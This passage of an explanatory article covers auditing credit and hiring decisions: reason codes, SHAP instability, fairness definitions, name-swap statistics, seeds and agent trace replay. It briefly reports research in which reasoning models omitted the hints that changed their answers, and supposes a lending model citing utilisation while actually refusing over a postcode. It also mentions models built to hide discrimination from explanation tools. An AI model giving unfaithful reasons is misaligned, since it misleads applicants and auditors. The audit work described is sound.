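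Customers of commercial services have less control. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. Morla and colleagues could set neither a temperature nor a seed in the software they used to reach Anthropic's models. IBM's watsonx service accepts both, but three of the four models that Khatchadourian and Franco ran there still produced varying text at temperature zero. Neither setting controls how the provider groups a customer's requests with other customers' requests. A lender that needs exact reruns is therefore better off running an openly available model on its own servers, where it can choose the version, the hardware and the deterministic mode.

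## Can the same denial come with different reasons?

The credit card applicant scores 612 every time, but the lender can lawfully give her two different sets of reasons. This is because a factor counts as a weakness only in comparison with other people's results, and the lender chooses the comparison.

The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B describes two methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score" or among all applicants. It then names the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. The table applies both methods to her scorecard, using invented averages.

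| | Applicant | Average just above the cutoff | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 175 | 165 | −10 | 195 | 20 |
| Utilisation | 110 | 118 | 8 | 128 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 95 | 110 | 15 | 105 | 10 |
| Recent inquiries | 32 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Total, with 200 base points | 612 | 625 | 13 | 660 | 48 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she lost the most on length of credit history and then on utilisation. Her payment history is better than theirs, so the notice would not mention it. When she is compared with all applicants, payment history becomes the first reason and utilisation the second. The first notice suggests waiting for her accounts to age, and the second suggests looking for late payments in her file. Neither method uses random numbers, and each gives the same list every time.

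The commentary also allows any other method that produces substantially similar results, but it does not address whether a lender may switch methods between applicants. Lenders may calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it, so a lender that updates them every month could give different reasons to two people with identical files. To check a notice, an auditor therefore needs to know the comparison group as well as the applicant's points.

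The comparison group also matters for more complex models. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) trained a tree ensemble on simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five repetitions. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had barely passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching between the two groups changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the simulation's true risk formula changed it for only about 7%.

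In the most extreme example, the applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of a credit limit. The randomly chosen group also used 53% on average, but only about half had paid late, so delinquency was the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, but they used only 27% of their limits, so use of credit became the leading reason.

### Dividing a gap with Shapley values

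On a scorecard, the shortfalls add up to the gap, here 15 + 8 − 10 = 13 points. They may not add up when factors interact. Suppose a different model also gives the applicant 612 and gives a comparison applicant 625, and the two differ only in utilisation and length of credit history. The lender can run the model on records that combine one applicant's utilisation with the other's length of credit history.

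| Utilisation taken from | Length of history taken from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison applicant | Comparison applicant | 625 |
| Refused applicant | Comparison applicant | 621 |
| Comparison applicant | Refused applicant | 619 |
| Refused applicant | Refused applicant | 612 |

Her utilisation alone costs 4 points and her shorter history alone costs 6, but together they cost 13. The other 3 points come from the combination, and how the lender divides them depends on which factor it replaces first. If it starts with utilisation, utilisation costs 4 points and history 9. If it starts with history, history costs 6 and utilisation 7. A factor's Shapley value is its average cost over all possible orders:

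utilisation = (4 + 7) / 2 = 5.5

length of history = (9 + 6) / 2 = 7.5

The two values add up to 13, and length of history is the leading reason. Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies it to credit refusals and measures the values from a baseline.

For a model with d factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

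φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

S runs over every set of factors that leaves out i. To find v(S), the lender takes the factors in S from the applicant and the rest from the comparison group, and averages the model's scores over that group. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the factors in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

### Why KernelSHAP varies and TreeSHAP does not

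Two factors require four scores, but twenty require 2²⁰, or about a million, for each member of the comparison group. KernelSHAP, a popular method that works with any model, therefore usually scores only a random sample of the combinations and estimates the Shapley values from those scores with a weighted regression. A new sample gives slightly different estimates, which can change the order of two factors of nearly equal weight.

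TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of tree models. A tree six tests deep has at most 64 endpoints, and whether a record reaches a given endpoint depends on at most six factors. The program can use those factors to calculate exactly what each endpoint contributes to each Shapley value. Because the ensemble's score is the sum of its trees' outputs, the program then adds up the Shapley values from the separate trees. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives a complete proof for one version of the method. The number of steps is roughly proportional to the number of trees, times the endpoints per tree, times the square of the depth. For 300 trees of this size, that is 300 × 64 × 36, or about 690,000 steps, however many factors the application contains.

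Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on two public datasets of borrowers, one with 20 factors and the other with 23. They trained tree ensembles and picked 50 applicants from each dataset. They explained each applicant's result 30 times with each method and setting, without changing the model. They measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of reasons that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on at least one. The table shows the average overlap.

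| Method and samples | 20 factors, top three | 20 factors, top five | 23 factors, top three | 23 factors, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 100 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| KernelSHAP, 500 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| KernelSHAP, 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| KernelSHAP, 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a mean overlap of 0.76, the share of comparisons that give different sets of three reasons could be anywhere from 24% to 48%. Zhou and colleagues interpret the 0.76 as about one run in four, which is right only if the lists that differ have no reasons in common. If they differ in just one reason, they share two reasons out of four in total, an overlap of 0.5. The mean is 0.24 below a perfect score, so 0.24 / 0.5 = 48% of comparisons would then differ. The same calculation gives 29% to 58% for the other dataset. With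 5,000 samples, the ranges fall to 3–6% and 7–14%.

They also describe 100 samples as the common default. But according to the documentation of SHAP, the software package that includes both methods, KernelSHAP's default is 2,048 plus twice the number of factors, or about 2,090 for these datasets. With that many samples, the average overlap for the top three reasons would probably be between 0.88 and 0.97.

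Zhou and colleagues argue that legal compliance requires an overlap of exactly 1. The commentary on Regulation B does not support a rule this strict, since it accepts two methods that can produce different lists of reasons for the same person. But an overlap below 1 shows that the lender's reasons depend partly on chance, which is hard to defend when an exact method is available.

### Models without an exact shortcut

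TreeSHAP works only for tree models, so a lender that uses a neural network generally has to sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a neural network confidently predicted that an applicant was a bad risk. One run of the explanation program listed the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top reasons. Another listed savings, the checking account and credit history.

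On a larger dataset with 10 factors, the leading reason for predictions by the same type of network differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. Ten factors have only 1,024 combinations, few enough for KernelSHAP to try them all, so the variation probably came from the comparison group of 100 past borrowers, which the researchers redrew for each run. On two smaller datasets, the leading reason stayed first about 96–97% of the time.

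The reasons for a decision can change between runs even when the decision does not. On the larger dataset, some models' reasons varied more for confident predictions than for borderline ones. An applicant far below the cutoff might be refused on every run but receive different reasons if several factors count against them about equally.

Retraining the model can change the reasons too. On the smaller datasets, retraining usually changed them more than rerunning the explanation did. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) ranked the factors in each of 100 trained models of credit card default by their total influence across all borrowers. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four, but one repayment status factor ranged from 15th to 61st.

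Quadrupling the number of samples halves the sampling error but takes more computation. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions, or roughly 10 seconds each. A lender could reasonably run the program for several minutes on a refusal. It could also fix the seed, although Hwang and colleagues report that KernelSHAP's seed setting has no effect on which combinations it samples. Even a working seed would only make the program repeat one of its possible lists, which might not be the most accurate one.

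### Repeatable reasons that mislead

An exact, repeatable method can still give different reasons under different settings. SHAP's documentation describes two versions of TreeSHAP. One fills in missing factors from a background dataset, which serves as the comparison group, and the other uses the number of training records that went down each branch of a tree. The program uses the first by default when given a background dataset, so a lender that starts supplying one may change its reasons without changing the credit model. A software update can also change the reasons. Since version 0.47.0, KernelSHAP has by default kept only the 10 factors it ranks as most important.

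The choice of background can bias every explanation in the same direction. SHAP's documentation mentions a background of all zeros as a simple example. SHAP would then compare each applicant with someone who has 0% utilisation, which is good for a score, and no credit history, which is usually bad. The explanations would tend to list utilisation as a reason for denial and hardly ever a short history. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the background to fit the question. If an applicant asks why the lender turned her down, a comparison with typical borrowers may show only that some of her figures are better than average.

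For large datasets, the documentation suggests k-means, which groups similar records and replaces each group with one summary record. Hwang and colleagues found that this made the reasons much more repeatable but moved them away from the full-dataset results. With a decision tree, the top three reasons differed from the full-dataset result by more than the researchers' benchmark in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for randomly drawn backgrounds. The values are not necessarily wrong, because the summary records define a different comparison, but a lender should not present them as a comparison with all its past borrowers.

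Bauer and colleagues warn that a lender could also choose the comparison group to make a sensitive factor seem less influential. Suppose a model relies heavily on postcodes, and everyone in the comparison group lives in the refused applicant's postcode. Replacing her postcode with theirs changes nothing, so the postcode's Shapley value is zero.

Mixing records can also create people who could not exist. If the program takes the balance from one person and the credit limit from another but leaves utilisation unchanged, the three figures contradict each other. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by replacing all three together. This gives one value for all three combined, so the lender still has to work out whether to name the balance, the limit or the utilisation.

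A dishonest lender could exploit the artificial records that explanation programs generate. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which researchers built models that discriminated against real applicants but not on these records. On financial datasets, this kept the sensitive factor out of the top reasons in 85–100% of test cases.

Even an accurate calculation can mislead the applicant. In Sudjianto and Burakov's extreme example, the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the credit file was the second most important reason for the low score when the applicant was compared with randomly chosen people. Their simulated risk formula treated young files as less risky when utilisation was high. Regulation B lets a lender write "length of credit history" without saying whether it was too short or too long, so the applicant would probably conclude, wrongly,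 that it was too short.

### Reasons written by language models

A lender can calculate the reasons for a denial with one program and have a language model put them into words. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested part of this process with GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave the models ranked lists of the factors behind loan predictions and asked them to return the rankings. All but one of the 3,000 outputs matched. In the exception, Claude changed delinquencies in the "Past 2 Years" to the "Past 2 Months", which would make a real notice inaccurate. The models returned lists of factor names rather than denial letters, so the test does not show how often a model would add or distort a reason when writing a full letter.

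The models did much worse when they had to identify the reasons themselves. Geng and colleagues gave them a borrower's 24 factors, the credit model's predicted risk and the actual outcome of the loan, and asked for the four most important factors. The table shows what share of the credit model's own top four they identified on average. Random guessing would get about 17%.

| | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | Tree ensemble, no examples | Tree ensemble, two examples |
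|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models relied on general ideas about credit risk. The models' choices may have been sensible, but a lender that used them would be giving plausible reasons instead of its actual ones. Part of the mismatch may come from the reference lists. For logistic regression, Geng and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the borrower's value. This measures every factor from zero, and another baseline could have produced a different top four. All three language models are now old, but a newer one given only the borrower's data and the prediction would also produce guesses.

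When a language model makes the credit decision itself, the calculation behind the decision is its own. But it produces its reasons in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe what determined the decision. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These were exam questions and early reasoning models, so the percentages do not carry over to credit decisions today. A lending model could fail in the same way by refusing an applicant because of her postcode and writing that her credit utilisation is too high.

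A lender can check the reason given in a denial letter by changing the factor it cites and running the application again, several times if the output varies. If the letter cites credit utilisation of 75% but the model is just as likely to refuse the applicant at 30%, utilisation probably didn't decide the case, unless another factor was enough for a refusal on its own. The check is more sensitive if the model scores both possible answers, because the lender can then see whether the score changed even when the decision stayed the same. Comparing letters from repeated runs can't replace this check, because a model could cite utilisation every time and still fail it.

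## How can one decision be tested for discrimination when the output varies?

A lender can check a stated reason by changing one input and running the application again. An auditor can test for discrimination the same way, by changing the applicant's sex or name. But if the software sometimes gives different answers to identical applications, a changed result may be due to chance. The auditor also needs a definition of discrimination against one person, and researchers have proposed two formal ones.

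### Two definitions of fairness to one person

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define individual fairness as treating similar people similarly. They assume a measure d(x, y), between 0 and 1, of how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for the decision. If M(x) stands for the probabilities of each outcome for applicant x, the software is fair when, for every pair of applicants,

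distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y).

For a yes-or-no decision, the distance on the left is the difference between the two approval probabilities. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and the software approves one of them 90% of the time, it must approve the other between 85% and 95% of the time.

This definition does not require determinism. A lottery that gives similar applicants similar odds satisfies it, even though some win and others lose. A strict cutoff of 620 violates it, because an applicant with 620 points always gets the card and a nearly identical one with 619 never does.

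Auditors rarely have the measure d. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of a company comparing job applicants with the same experience but different degrees. Someone has to quantify the difference between a bachelor's and a master's degree, and the company may never have done so. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking experts to score a small sample of pairs, but says that a sample cannot guarantee fairness for every pair.

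Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, instead compare a person with herself. If A is her protected attribute, such as sex, and X is the rest of her file, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair when

P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′. The right-hand side is the probability of the same outcome if her attribute had been a′.

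To calculate it, the auditor needs a causal model of how the attribute affects everything else in the file. Suppose a woman's application shows a two-year career break. If she had been a man, the break might not have happened, so changing only the entry for sex would leave some of the effect of sex in place. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. An auditor with one rejected application seldom has the evidence to settle these choices.

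### Changing the attribute and scoring again

A simpler test asks only whether the software itself used the attribute. The auditor changes the attribute, along with any proxies (data that stand in for it), and compares the two scores. Jay Barach, an independent researcher, developed a version of this test in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, published in August 2026. His score shift is

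Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x_P→0),

where s(x) is the applicant's actual score and s(x_P→0) is her score after the auditor sets the protected attributes and their proxies to the values of the favoured group. The method flags a decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. In one example, an applicant scored 28.1 and the system rejected her. With the protected attributes changed she scored 66.3, enough to advance, so the shift was about −38 points.

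Barach tested the method on two public datasets. Adult contains US census records, and he treated an income above $50,000 as advancing in a job application. COMPAS contains criminal defendants' risk assessments, and he treated a low-risk rating as the good outcome. For each dataset he trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on all the data, including race and, for Adult, sex and whether the person was over 40. He then audited the models as if they were hiring software.

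On the Adult dataset, changing the protected attributes changed 8.0% of 14,653 decisions. About 132 decisions, or 0.90% of the total, were labelled "harmed" because the model rejected people it would otherwise have advanced. Ranking decisions by the size of the shift identified the changed ones with an area under the curve of 0.963, which is the probability that a randomly chosen changed decision ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one. Flagging people by group gave 0.672, and guessing would give 0.5. Reviewers who looked at the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the harmed people.

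These figures are less impressive than they look because the test and the outcome it is meant to detect are calculated from the same two scores. A decision counts as changed if the scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, and the shift is the difference between them. An auditor who has both scores can list the 132 harmed people directly. Ranking decisions by the size of the shift is less useful, because reviewers would have to read 34% of all decisions to find 80% of the harmed people. Ranking decisions by how close they were to the cutoff, without any information on sex or race, already gave 0.883.

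Some of the results also don't fit the described method. Setting everyone's sex to male cannot by itself change a man's score, yet men's scores fell on average when Barach applied the supposedly favourable values. Another 7.1% of decisions, more than half of those in which the person had advanced, became rejections. Either the experiment used a different baseline, or the model favoured one of the groups labelled as disadvantaged, perhaps people over 40.

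Neither dataset contains hiring decisions, so the percentages do not show how much discrimination an auditor would find in real hiring software. The method also misses any proxy that the auditor doesn't list. When Barach reversed every flagged decision on Adult, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.078 to only 0.449. He attributes the remaining gap to features he had classed as merit, such as education and working hours, which are correlated with sex.

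The method also assumes that s(x) is a fixed number, which is true of a logistic regression but not of many language models. In tests by Morla and colleagues, Claude Haiku's scores for one job candidate varied so much that, if the variation follows a bell curve, two identical calls would differ by about 5 points on average. A shift of 8 points from one pair of calls would therefore be weak evidence of discrimination.

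### How often chance looks like discrimination

Suppose an auditor submits one job application under two names, Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington, to a screener that passes it 90% of the time whatever the name. The results differ if the screener passes Emily and rejects Lakisha, or the reverse:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

An auditor who runs each version once will therefore see a difference 18% of the time without any discrimination. In general, if the pass rates are p and q, the chance of a difference is

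p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula in a study of medical decisions. The terms 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q) are the flip rates from rerunning each version unchanged, which the paper calls the instability floor. Discrimination adds only the square of the difference in pass rates. If the screener passes Emily 90% of the time and Lakisha 80%, the average floor is 25% and discrimination adds one percentage point.

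Discrimination can even make the results for two names differ less often. If the screener always passes Emily and passes Lakisha 90% of the time, their results differ in only 10% of paired runs, compared with 18% when both pass 90% of the time. A low rate of differing results is therefore not evidence of fairness, and the auditor has to count how often each name does better.

In a small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions by a medical agent. Rerunning the cases with an unchanged description changed 5 of 24, so the 6 changes alone don't show discrimination. The pilot was too small to settle whether the agent discriminated, and some of its prompts also differed by mistake. In a larger test, the researchers ran 16 cases ten times each without changing anything, and the agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons.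 As with GPT-4.1-mini, the differences came from a minority of cases, and all ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

### Why it takes about 200 runs of each version

To measure the difference for one applicant, the auditor has to run both versions many times. Suppose the true pass rates are 90% for Emily and 80% for Lakisha. With n independent runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between the observed rates is

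√[(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / n] = 0.5 / √n.

For significance at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. It varies around the true difference, and in 80% of audits it will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the discrimination, the auditor therefore needs a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

0.1 = 2.80 × 0.5 / √n, so √n = 14 and n = 196.

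The test takes about 200 runs of each version. Telling 90% from 88% would take about 3,800 runs of each. The auditor should mix the two versions in random order, so that an update to the model during the test affects both.

The runs can be cheap. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, paid between $0.07 and $6.81 for 3,120 responses, depending on the model. At those prices, 400 runs would cost between 1 and 87 cents, though a long application would cost more. Getting access is harder, since a rejected applicant can't normally submit her application to an employer's software 400 times.

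An auditor can avoid most of the runs if the software reports probabilities, because one run of each version would then show the 90% and 80%. Probabilities can also show a bias that doesn't appear in the final choices. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested models that return a choice with a probability instead of text. One of them, Jev, which companies already use to score job candidates, chose "unknown" for 99.5% of ambiguous questions about social groups, but the probabilities it gave to the other answers still leaned towards stereotypes.

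Setting the temperature to zero can't replace repeated runs if the employer's system uses a higher temperature. A model that passes Emily 90% of the time and Lakisha 80% of the time at the higher temperature would pass both every time at zero, apart from arithmetic noise, so the test would not detect the discrimination. If the rates were 51% and 49%, the model would always pass Emily and reject Lakisha at zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend auditing a system with the settings it uses in practice.

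### What repeated runs cannot show

Suppose the employer's software rejected Lakisha, and 400 runs confirm pass rates of 90% and 80%. The gap is good evidence that the software treats her name worse, but it does not show that the name decided her case. Out of every 100 draws, 20 reject Lakisha and 10 reject Emily. If all 10 draws that reject Emily also reject Lakisha, then half of Lakisha's rejections would have been passes under the name Emily. If none of them do, all of her rejections would have been passes. Repeated runs with new random numbers give the same two pass rates in either case.

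As with the lender's lottery, the auditor must reuse the recorded random numbers to find out what would have happened in her case. With a language model, the result also depends on sampling, the step in which the software uses those numbers to choose words.

In Gumbel-max sampling, the software draws a random number u_t for each possible token t from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It then chooses the token with the highest value of

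log p_t + u_t,

where p_t is the token's probability. Over many draws, it chooses each token exactly as often as its probability requires. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use the method to work out what a model would have written if part of the text had been different. They change the text, recalculate the probabilities and keep the original random numbers.

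The table applies this to Lakisha's rejection, assuming the model answers with a single token, "pass" or "reject". It shows two possible sets of random numbers, either of which would have led to the rejection.

| Random numbers in the original run | Lakisha (pass 80%) | Emily (pass 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 for "pass", 1.5 for "reject" | Pass −0.52, reject −0.11: rejected | Pass −0.41, reject −0.80: passed |
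| −0.3 for "pass", 2.5 for "reject" | Pass −0.52, reject 0.89: rejected | Pass −0.41, reject 0.20: rejected |

If the software drew 1.5 for "reject", Lakisha was rejected because of her name. If it drew 2.5, Emily would have been rejected too. Without a record of the draw, the auditor can only say that the two explanations are equally likely, because with this method Emily would have passed in exactly half of the cases where Lakisha was rejected. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to draw random numbers that are consistent with an observed text when nobody recorded the originals. Those numbers give the auditor a range of possible answers but don't show which one applied to Lakisha.

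Reusing random numbers also makes the difference in pass rates easier to estimate. If the name has no effect on the probabilities, both versions always give the same result, so the false differences in 18% of pairs disappear. With rates of 90% and 80%, the results differ in 10% of pairs, always in Emily's favour. The variance of the difference falls from 0.25 to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so by the same formula as before, the auditor needs about 71 pairs instead of 196. Each pair needs a new seed, since repeating one seed would only repeat one result. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that using shared random numbers to compare different models required up to 75% fewer samples.

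### Where shared seeds fail

A different sampler can change the verdict even with the same probabilities and seed. Suppose the pass rates are 60% for Emily and 40% for Lakisha. With Gumbel-max sampling and shared random numbers, their results differ in 20% of draws, always in Emily's favour. Another sampler might draw one number between 0 and 1, then choose the more likely answer if the number is below 0.6 and the less likely one otherwise. A draw of 0.3 then passes Emily and rejects Lakisha, while a draw of 0.8 rejects Emily and passes Lakisha. Their results differ in every draw, and 40% of the differences favour Lakisha.

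The pass rates are the same in both systems, so an auditor needs the sampling code, as well as the rates and the seed, to tell what would have happened to Lakisha under another name. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is a form of Gumbel-max. If no tokens are discarded before sampling, Gumbel-max switches to another answer only if that answer has become more likely relative to the original one. But many systems first discard unlikely tokens, and Chatzi and colleagues warn that the method may then lose this stability.

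An applicant might reasonably object to a verdict that depends on how a programmer wrote the sampler. But the pass rates show that the name lowered her chances whichever sampler the employer used.

Shared seeds also help less when the model writes a long text before it decides. Once the two versions differ by a word, the random number that helped choose "reject" in one text may help choose an unrelated word in the other. Young and Matthews changed patients' race and sex in medical cases and got results that fit this explanation. In the median test, the answers differed 0.89 times as often with a shared seed as without one. Sharing a seed helped substantially for most models that answered directly, but not for those that reasoned at length first.

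### Name-swap studies of hiring

Researchers have long sent employers identical applications under different names to test for discrimination, and they now do the same with language models. Most of the recent hiring studies did not measure how often a model gives different answers to the same application.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications each. The two applications in a pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Models released from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

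Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, treated the answers as deterministic and reported no repeated runs. The average gap between names is still meaningful, because random flips are as likely to favour one name as the other if names make no difference. GPT-3.5-turbo passed only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443, an excess of 510 that chance alone is very unlikely to produce. But as many as 886 of the 1,396 differing pairs could be noise, and without repeated runs nobody can tell which ones.

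Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates of Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points. They also used a temperature of zero, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee determinism and that their error margins leave out variation between runs.

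When the models ranked several candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average, which is at least comparable to the effect of any name. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that swapping two answer options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model. An auditor who changes a name therefore has to keep everything else in the same order.

Morla and colleagues compared six groups of names, submitting each version two or three times, and found an error in an earlier draft of their paper. They had divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores by the difference between two identical runs, and had taken a ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial disparity. But if random scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest of six is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two, so almost all of the apparent disparity was noise.

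A corrected analysis showed a small effect in four of the hiring tests, where names typical of White men scored lowest. The effect was between 0.16 and 0.31 standard deviations of the model's run-to-run noise. To detect an effect of that size in one person's scores, an auditor would need roughly 160 to 610 runs of each version of the application. Averages over many applications can reveal a bias that two or three runs of a single application would almost certainly miss.

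The choice of names adds another source of error. In one test by Young and Matthews, a model appeared to rate other patients' pain 0.133 points higher than White men's on a ten-point scale when the White man was called Greg Baker. When he was called Todd Walsh, the gap was 0.010. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé screening, uses 40 first names for each of eight groups, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a particular name from the effect of the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that using signals other than names for the same group can change both the size and the direction of the measured bias. An auditor working on one rejection should therefore try several names from each group and test other clues in the application, such as a club or a school.

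## What record lets an outsider check a decision later?

An auditor can find out whether Lakisha would have passed under the name Emily only if the employer kept the random numbers from her run. Other records, such as last year's credit file or the exact text a language model received, are just as easy to lose, so a trace has to capture them all on the day of the decision. The table lists what a trace should contain for three kinds of system.

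| | Scorecard | Tree ensemble | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Application number, date and time | The same | The same, with a separate number for each attempt |
| Input | The credit file as received, with its source | The same | The same, plus the full text sent to the model |
| Preprocessing | Bands and the rule for missing values | The code that calculates each factor | The prompt template and the rule for choosing and ordering documents |
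| Model | The points table | The model file | The weights or, for a rented model, the provider's exact version name |
| Settings | Cutoff and any band for manual review | The same | Temperature, sampling method, stopping rule and tool definitions |
| Random values | None, unless the lender holds a lottery | The same | The seed and the generator's position at each step |
| Intermediate results | Points for each factor | The score | Every output, tool request, tool result, error and retry |
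| Software and hardware | Program version | Program and library versions | The same, plus the type and number of processors |
| Outcome | Decision, reasons, comparison group and letter | The same, plus the explanation program's settings | Final text, the decision that the software read from it, and the letter |
| People | Anyone who reviewed the case, and what they saw | The same | The same |

A trace can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. *Replayable Financial Agents* gives two examples from its own experiments. The logs for Anthropic's models recorded a temperature of zero, although the software had never sent a temperature. And when the software could not find a valid decision in a model's text, it filled in the last option on the list without marking it as a default. In a lender's system, the trace could then include a refusal that no model made.

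An agent's trace should store text as token IDs because, as *AgentReplay* (2026) notes, converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens. Some existing trace formats record enough detail to resend every request word for word. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes 10,056 published agent sessions recorded in this much detail, averaging 24 model calls each.

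Recording software can also miss events. *LEDGER* (2026), a tool for auditing agents, therefore keeps a copy of the whole transcript and marks entries that are missing or unfamiliar. Repeated runs would not reveal a gap if the recorder drops the same event every time, because the records would still match. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) found this problem in tests of financial agents.

### Replaying a refusal

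Suppose a lender's agent fetched an applicant's credit file, calculated her credit utilisation, searched the lending policy, checked her income and then refused her application. A year later she complains, and an auditor replays the case.

An outside auditor first restores the archived model, prompt, settings and software on the same type of hardware. The auditor calculates a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes, and checks it against the hash in the trace. The auditor then reruns the agent with the recorded input and seed, and supplies the answer from the trace whenever the agent requests information.

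Next, the auditor compares the two runs in order. Both calculate a utilisation of 75%. In step 3, the original run searched the policy for "high utilisation", but the replay searches for "missing credit limit" and then approves the application. He concentrates on this first difference because everything after it follows from a different search. If the model received identical text up to that point, he looks for the first token that differs. Almost equal scores for the two candidate tokens suggest a rounding error. If the original token scores far below the new one, he probably has the wrong model version or settings.

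An outsider can still check the later steps. He gives the model the original record through step 3 and tests whether it produces the recorded step 4. He then gives it the original record through step 4 and tests for step 5.

The auditor also has to decide how much must match between runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes five levels: the decision, which tools the agent used, their order, the requests it sent them and the results it received. In one test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26%. With another model, the decision changed in three cases even though the order of tools stayed the same. A different order may be harmless, but a lookup that is missing from one run may change the information the agent had.

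Agreement also depends on the number of runs. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs all agree in 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% of cases, and eight runs all agree in 43%.

### Stored answers instead of new ones

If the replayed agent fetched the credit file again, it would get today's file. Repeating the agent's requests could also add an inquiry to the applicant's credit file, which could lower her score, or send her a second refusal letter. *AgentReplay*, which tests the speed of AI servers, avoids these side effects by following the recorded steps and only imitating each tool's delay.

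The same applies to documents. Khatchadourian and Franco record the version of the document collection and the origin of each passage, so that an auditor can replay a decision months later even if the documents have changed. Someone still has to keep the old versions, because a hash can show that the lending policy has changed but can't recover the earlier text.

When the replay takes a new path, it makes requests that have no stored answer. In the example, the trace has no result for the search "missing credit limit". *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends setting a rule for such requests in advance. The auditor could stop the replay at that point, or search an archived copy of the policy and note that he did so. Fetching everything again makes sense only if he wants to know whether the lender would approve the applicant today.

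### Why a log alone proves little

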